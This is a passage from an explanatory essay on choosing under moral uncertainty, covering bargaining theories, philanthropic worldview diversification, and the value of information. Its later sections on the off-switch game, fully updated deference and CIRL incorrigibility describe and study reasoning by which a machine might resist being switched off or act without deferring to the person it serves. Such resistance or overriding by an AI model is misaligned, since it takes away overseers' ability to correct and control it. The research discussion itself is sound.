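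Suppose a donor gives a share x of her money to the charity that is best under H1 and the rest to the one that is best under H2, so that the scores are 10x under H1 and 10(1 − x) under H2. If the fallback is the worst score under each hypothesis, which is 0, the formula gives x = p, so she divides her money in proportion to her credences. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains, so this matches the earlier case of diminishing returns with η = 1.

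Now suppose the fallback is doing nothing, which scores 0 on H2 but −L on H1. The best share for H1 becomes

x = p − (1 − p) × L/10

or zero if this is negative. At even credences, H1's charity gets nothing once L reaches 10. Its representative is so afraid of failed talks that she will accept almost any deal. If the donor has 99 percent credence in H1, an L of 990 has the same effect, and the whole budget goes to a hypothesis with 1 percent credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining resists fanaticism better than MEC but isn't immune to it.

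When the worst scores are used as the fallback, adding a bad option can also change what bargaining chooses. Earlier, adding option D, which scored 0 on H1 and −90 on H2, switched normalization's choice from the compromise C to A. At even credences, bargaining also switches from C to A. Without D, the product of the gains is 64 for C and 0 for A. With D, H2's fallback drops to −90, and the products become 784 for C and 900 for A. To fix this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take the worst scores only from options on the Pareto frontier, which excludes D. The same fix works for normalization.

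The marketplace theory has a less arbitrary fallback, since each representative spends her own money. But this favours a representative who has a lot of money and whose preferred use of it harms the other side. At 80 percent credence in total utilitarianism, Jane's contract in Procreation still scores about −4.3 on anti-natalism, so on that view she would do better to give nothing. If the fallback were doing nothing, she would give about 10 percent to fertility and 90 percent to nets under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, instead of 56 and 44. The choice of fallback can matter as much here as an exchange rate does under MEC.

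### One decision or several

Bargaining works best when the representatives can trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. Its results therefore depend on which issues the agent considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of *small worlds* and illustrate it with a case called Two Binary Choices.

Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. Each pair of scores in the table lists total utilitarianism first.

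| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision with four options, the representatives agree to let two die and fund the work on extinction. Each gives up 1 point to gain 19. If she treats the choices separately, neither representative has anything to offer the other, and the Nash solution is a coin toss each time. The two tosses together have an expected score of 0 on each theory, compared with 9 for the agreement. If the scores share a scale, MEC reaches the better result either way, because adding up the scores for each issue separately gives the same answer as adding them all at once.

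Newberry and Ord face the same difficulty with their parliament. If the delegates consider one narrow question at a time, their decisions can go in a circle, like Ursula's, or add up to a plan that every delegate thinks is worse than some other plan. If they consider every choice in a lifetime together, these problems disappear, but nobody can work out what they would decide. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament.

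Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a more principled answer, which they call *decisionism*. Under decisionism, an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should consider them together and will reach the agreement. She doesn't have to consider a complete plan for the rest of her life, because she can't decide on one now.

This handles the example only because Jenny knows about both choices at the start. If she hears about the $1 million after the emergency is over, she has to decide about the killing on its own, and the bargaining theory again gives her no reason to prefer letting two die. Decisionism also implies that two people with the same beliefs and opportunities should sometimes act differently because one can plan further ahead. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that MEC with normalized scores has a small-worlds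 problem too. Normalizing each of Jenny's choices separately does produce two ties.

### Dividing philanthropic budgets

Large donors already divide money between moral outlooks. The best-known example is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that many of the grantmaker's comparisons depended on very debatable questions, such as whether chickens matter hardly at all compared with humans or at least 1 to 10 percent as much. Open Philanthropy therefore chose to put significant resources behind several *worldviews*, which combine moral positions with views about facts and evidence, but stressed that the division did not have to be even.

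Much of the reasoning doesn't depend on bargaining. According to Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification*, giving ten times as much in one area might accomplish only twice as much good. If returns followed the earlier formula, η would be about 0.7, and an agent with credences of 60 and 40 percent would split its budget 64 to 36 under MEC. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, also wanted to build expertise in several fields so that it could change direction as it learned.

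Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, moved closer to a bargaining model. He proposed dividing capital into "buckets" for different worldviews, taking into account credence, the total value at stake, and possible "fairness agreements" between them. Because it considers how much value is at stake, this method is more sensitive to stakes than the marketplace theory, but it also requires a way to compare value across worldviews.

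Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that separate budgets can miss changes that every worldview would consider better. Jane's representatives have the same problem before they sign a contract. Sempere grants that trade between worldviews could probably fix this, but he considers it a hack and suspects a deeper problem with the approach. To find the trades, a donor would also have to make more of the difficult comparisons between causes that separate budgets let them avoid.

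Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, still practises worldview diversification. In the organisation's newsletter, Klemin listed the concept among those essential to its grantmaking. In 2026, Coefficient Giving was rapidly expanding its work on AI and biosecurity while committing $1 billion to global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to Longterm Wiki, the organisation used to serve mainly one donor and now runs 13 funds for particular causes, open to many donors. An outside donor can put all her money into one fund, and the combined spending will still be spread across several worldviews.

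## When the chance to learn more keeps options open

Good Ventures wanted expertise in several fields partly so that it could change direction as it learned. An agent following MEC can have the same reason to keep its options open. The earlier proof that only the average score matters assumes that the agent learns nothing about which hypothesis is true while it acts. If the agent can learn, it may do better by delaying the choice, even if it sees no value in compromise.

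### What Jane gains by waiting

In Torn Up, a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane has 60 percent credence in the theory that favours deworming over soup kitchens. Giving to deworming now has an expected score of 3.4 per dollar. If she first finds out which theory is true, each dollar scores 5 either way. She should therefore wait if waiting preserves more than 68 percent (3.4/5) of what her money can achieve.

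Jane can't count on finding out, however. Suppose she learns the truth with probability q, and otherwise learns nothing and gives to deworming after all. If delay keeps a fraction k of her money's value, waiting is worth

k × (5q + 3.4 × (1 − q)) = k × (3.4 + 1.6q)

per dollar. This is more than 3.4 when k is greater than 3.4/(3.4 + 1.6q).

| Chance of learning the truth | Share of value that delay must keep |
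|---|---|
| 100% | 68% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 25% | 89% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 1% | 99.5% |

The case for waiting also weakens as Jane becomes more confident. If she is sure to learn the truth, waiting is worthwhile only if it keeps at least 60 percent of the value when her credences are even, but 92 percent when she has 90 percent credence in one theory.

Evidence can help even if it doesn't settle the question. Suppose a year of study is equally likely to raise her credence in the deworming theory to 80 percent or lower it to 40 percent. At 40 percent she would switch to soup kitchens, and the chance to make that switch raises her expected score from 3.4 to 3.8. If the study could only move her credence to 65 or 55 percent, she would give to deworming either way, so studying would not raise her expected score.

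Since the comparison is the same for every dollar, Jane should hold back either her whole fortune or none of it. Waiting makes her more likely to pick the right charity, but she will still give everything to one charity when she has finished learning.

Discussing the robot with 50.1 percent credence in the left-hand reward, Rohin Shah wrote that an agent that can gather information about the true reward almost always does worse if it optimizes the most likely or average reward as a stand-in. Armstrong agreed that things go wrong if an agent in a learning process acts as if it weren't in one. If the robot goes left at once, it expects a total reward of 501 over the next thousand turns, so it should be willing to spend up to 498 of those turns finding out which reward is true.

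### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general result about free information in 1967. Write E for a possible result of an observation, P(E) for its probability, and EV(a) for the expected value of option a. Then

Σ P(E) × max EV(a | E) ≥ max EV(a)

The left side is the expected value of looking first and then taking the best option given the result. The right side is the value of choosing now. An agent that looks first can still take the option it would have chosen without looking, but it can switch if the result gives another option a higher expected value. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this with American taxation. If each state has the tax regime that produces the most income there, total income must be at least as high as under any single national regime.

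According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), learning more before choosing is strictly better unless the same options would be best after every possible result. Torsell also traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and to Hosiasson in 1931.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent maximizes expected value, and is certain that it will still do so after the observation.
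- It is certain to update by *conditionalization*, which means that its new credence in a hypothesis is its old credence in that hypothesis given the result.
- Looking costs no money, time or opportunity.
- Looking doesn't change the options or what they are worth.
- The possible results don't overlap, so the agent knows which one it has observed.

Ahmed and Salow challenge the last assumption with a clock that has one hand and 60 unmarked positions. A glance narrows the hand's position to the true one and its two neighbours. For 60 cents, you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or a similar bet on even. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so you buy the even bet and lose. You would lose this way at every position, so you should refuse to look. Philosophers dispute whether this correctly describes what a glance tells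 you, but moral reflection may well be similar, because people often can't say exactly which views an argument has ruled out.

### What removes the reason to wait

The table covers two reasons not to wait, costly delay and a poor chance of learning anything. An agent can also lose the incentive to wait if it becomes too confident because it misunderstands its evidence. Suppose Jane reads ten essays in favour of deworming and thinks each one is twice as likely to exist if the deworming theory is true than if it is false. If she treats the essays as independent, her credence rises from 60 percent to more than 99.9 percent, and she will give at once unless waiting keeps nearly all of the money's value. But if all ten essays repeat one argument, her credence should be only 75 percent, and she should still wait to learn the truth if waiting keeps more than 80 percent of the money's value.

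A hypothesis on which waiting is very bad can also remove the incentive to wait. Suppose delay does no harm on Jane's two theories and is certain to reveal which is true, so waiting gains 1.6 per dollar. Now she gives 0.1 percent credence to a third hypothesis, on which each dollar she withholds today scores −2,000 and each dollar she gives scores 0. Her other credences shrink in proportion. Waiting still gains 0.999 × 1.6 ≈ 1.6 on her original theories, but it loses 0.001 × 2,000 = 2 on the new one. Jane should therefore give everything to deworming immediately, although she is 99.9 percent sure that waiting would do no harm.

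This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because on the third hypothesis, waiting to learn more risks a loss. Learning that the hypothesis is false wouldn't help Jane decide whether to wait, since she would have to take that risk to find out. The problem is another case of fanaticism. If the stakes are high enough, a hypothesis on which an irreversible step would be catastrophic can also keep an agent waiting for as long as the agent gives it any credence.

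### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the value of information to a machine that a person may want to switch off. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable its switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The robot in the game instead tries to maximize value for a person, but it doesn't know how much its planned action is worth to her, an amount called U. It can act at once, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the plan and let her decide.

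If the person knows U and chooses rationally, she allows the plan only when U is at least zero. The expected value of deferring to her is therefore the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than the expected value of acting at once or switching off, and it is greater than both if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, a software assistant, could book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob estimates that its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18.

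Because Rob can ask, the amount of uncertainty now matters as well as the average. If the range were −90 to 110, booking would still be worth 10 on average, but asking would be worth about 30. If Rob were certain that the hotel was worth exactly 10, asking would gain nothing. An agent that can't learn would treat these two cases and the original one alike, because the average is 10 in all three.

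The argument depends on the person being a good judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from deferring is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on how good the action is, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random.

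Making the robot more uncertain than its evidence supports may strengthen the incentive, but it also reduces the value the robot produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

They also point out that the person is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develops this into an objection he calls the "problem of fully updated deference".

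Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with a machine that assigns a 50% probability to people wanting red paperclips and 50% to their wanting yellow staples. Each product is worthless if people want the other. Making only one gives the machine an even chance of achieving everything, while making half of each guarantees that it achieves half. Letting people switch it off is better if they would then achieve more than half of what the machine could. With a million equally likely possibilities, anything more than a millionth would be enough.

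But the machine can also refuse to be switched off, find out what people want, and then produce that. The only loss is from the delay, so the reasoning that favored waiting in Jane's case favors resistance here. Being switched off also provides information, but the machine can no longer use it.

Resistance would be harmless if the machine ended up with the right values. Yudkowsky expects it wouldn't, because any learning rule people know how to write down would lead it to the wrong ones. In the paperclip example, the machine's set of hypotheses doesn't include the true one. It may learn people's favourite colour perfectly and then fill the universe with paperclips in that colour.

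Stuart Russell replies that this could happen only if designers gave the machine a prior that ruled out everything people want. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously and ask permission while it learned. He says that even if the prior excluded the true values but included some that were 0.1 percent different, people might still get 99.9 percent of the possible benefit, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone. He adds that the machine would announce a plan to "keep observing" like any other plan, so people could veto it unless it was certain to be harmless.

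Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops exploring well before it reaches certainty, once the drawbacks of gathering more information outweigh the benefits. It then maximizes the average over the remaining hypotheses, which is how MEC treats any uncertainty that an agent can't reduce. If the machine foresees this, it has a reason from the start to protect itself. The incentive to defer therefore lasts only while the machine expects to learn something useful from people's decisions.

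Who is right depends on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Stuart Russell's 99.9 percent figure depends on the assumption that a near miss in values would do people very little harm. That is far from guaranteed, because a wide search can turn a small flaw in a reward function into a large loss.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases where ordinary programming mistakes introduce errors into a machine's model of possible rewards and remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine maximizes a person's reward function while learning what that function is. Carey argues for designs that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified component works, even if the machine's prior over rewards is wrong.

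*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down appropriately, including that the person asks for a shutdown only when it's needed and that the agent knows what she has observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers problems in which agents can tamper with their own rewards, and proves that no single reward function makes an agent meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every such problem.

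### Misleading signals

Neth doubts that machines will always defer, even if people are their only source of information, partly because machines may not value learning. Good's theorem doesn't hold for agents that follow Buchak's risk-weighted theory, under which it can be rational to avoid free evidence because it might mislead. Designers who make a machine cautious to prevent one-sided action may therefore weaken its reason to ask. The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update by conditionalization, but exact conditionalization is too hard to compute in general. A sensible machine would give some probability to updating wrongly, and Neth has shown that any such probability makes it rational to refuse information in some situations.

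The other reason is that people's signals can be wrong. Suppose Rob now thinks the hotel's value to Alice is between −10 and 90, so booking at once is worth 40. If her answer is always right, asking is worth 40.5. But suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she deceives herself. There is a 90 percent chance that she would like the hotel, with an average value of 45, and a 10 percent chance that she wouldn't, with an average value of −5. Asking and then obeying is worth

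0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2 percent, so Rob should book without asking.

Good's theorem still holds here, because when Rob defers, he not only learns Alice's answer but also gives up the option of booking after a "no." At an ε of 2 percent, a "no" would leave him about 84 percent sure that Alice dislikes the hotel. Booking would still have an expected value of about 2.8, because she would gain much more if she liked it than she would lose if she didn't. Listening without deferring can't make Rob's choice worse, but he would book whatever Alice said.

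The more uncertain a machine is about what someone wants, the more often that person can be wrong before deferring to them stops being worthwhile. In the first hotel example, with a range of −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so Rob should ask unless Alice is wrong more than about 31 percent of the time. When the machine is confident, even a small error rate can make deference the worse choice. This is more worrying because a machine with a bad prior can be confident and wrong.

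Neth accepts that refusing to defer can be reasonable if the machine's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to keep machines safe even when their designers get such details wrong, and specifying a good prior over human preferences is probably as hard as specifying a good reward function. A machine also can't learn how reliable people are just by watching them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that inferring both what a person wants and how rational she is from her behaviour requires normative assumptions.

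### Is moral information different?

So far, Jane has treated the truth about morality like any other fact she might discover. Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *The Value of Normative Information* (2021) shows that this can be a mistake. In his example, Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or bet it on a fair coin toss, which gives her a mug worth 96 on heads and nothing on tails. She is considering ordinary expected value and Buchak's risk-weighted theory with r(p) = p², and thinks each is equally likely to be correct. An oracle offers to tell her which one is. She will gamble if it is expected value and keep the sticker if it is Buchak's theory.

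| Option | Expected value | Risk-weighted value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 |

Both theories rank asking the oracle below gambling, and asking has the lowest average of all. Under MEC, Rita should therefore turn down free information about how she ought to choose. Asking scores badly because each theory also evaluates what she would do if that theory were false. For instance, she would keep the sticker after learning that the risk-weighted theory is correct, and expected value counts that as a loss.

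Russell suggests using each theory's evaluation only in cases where that theory is true. Asking then scores 48 if expected value is correct and 32 if the risk-weighted theory is. The average is 40, which is better than either alternative.

Jane's waiting calculation needs the same correction. Her plan is to learn which theory is true and then give to the charity that is better under that theory. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that this charity will be deworming, so the plan's value per dollar is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 under the deworming theory and 2.6 under the soup kitchen theory. Weighted by her credences, the plan is worth 3.08, which is less than the 3.4 she gets by giving now. It is worth 5 only if she uses each theory's score for the cases where that theory is true, which was an unstated assumption in the earlier calculation.

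The correction creates a new conflict. Another of Russell's characters, Rico, has doubts like Rita's and follows the corrected rule. He can take a sure 23 or a gamble whose payoff depends on which theory is correct. If expected value is correct, the gamble also pays 23. If the risk-weighted theory is correct, two coin tosses determine the prize: 96 for two heads, 0 for heads then tails, and 32 if the first coin lands tails. On the risk-weighted theory the gamble is worth only 22, while on expected value the two options are equally good, so he should take the sure 23.

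Now suppose Rico can see the first coin before he decides. Under the risk-weighted theory, the gamble is then worth 24 if the coin lands heads and 32 if it lands tails, so he would gamble either way. Looking therefore leads to the same result as choosing the gamble now, which he thinks is worse than taking the 23. He should refuse to look, even though looking is free.

An agent that always welcomes moral information must therefore sometimes avoid empirical information, if it gives any credence to a risk-averse theory like Buchak's. Russell considers denying that moral information is always worth having, giving it priority over empirical information, or accepting that rational agents sometimes avoid both kinds. He doesn't know which is right. The first two options would mean that moral and empirical uncertainty have different structures, which would count against the premise that an agent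 should treat them alike.

The conflict comes from doubt about how to treat risk. Russell notes that doubt about how valuable outcomes are need not cause it. Jane's two theories disagree only about which charity does more good. With the corrected scores, she can value both kinds of information, and her case for waiting depends on how much she would lose by waiting and how likely she is to learn anything.
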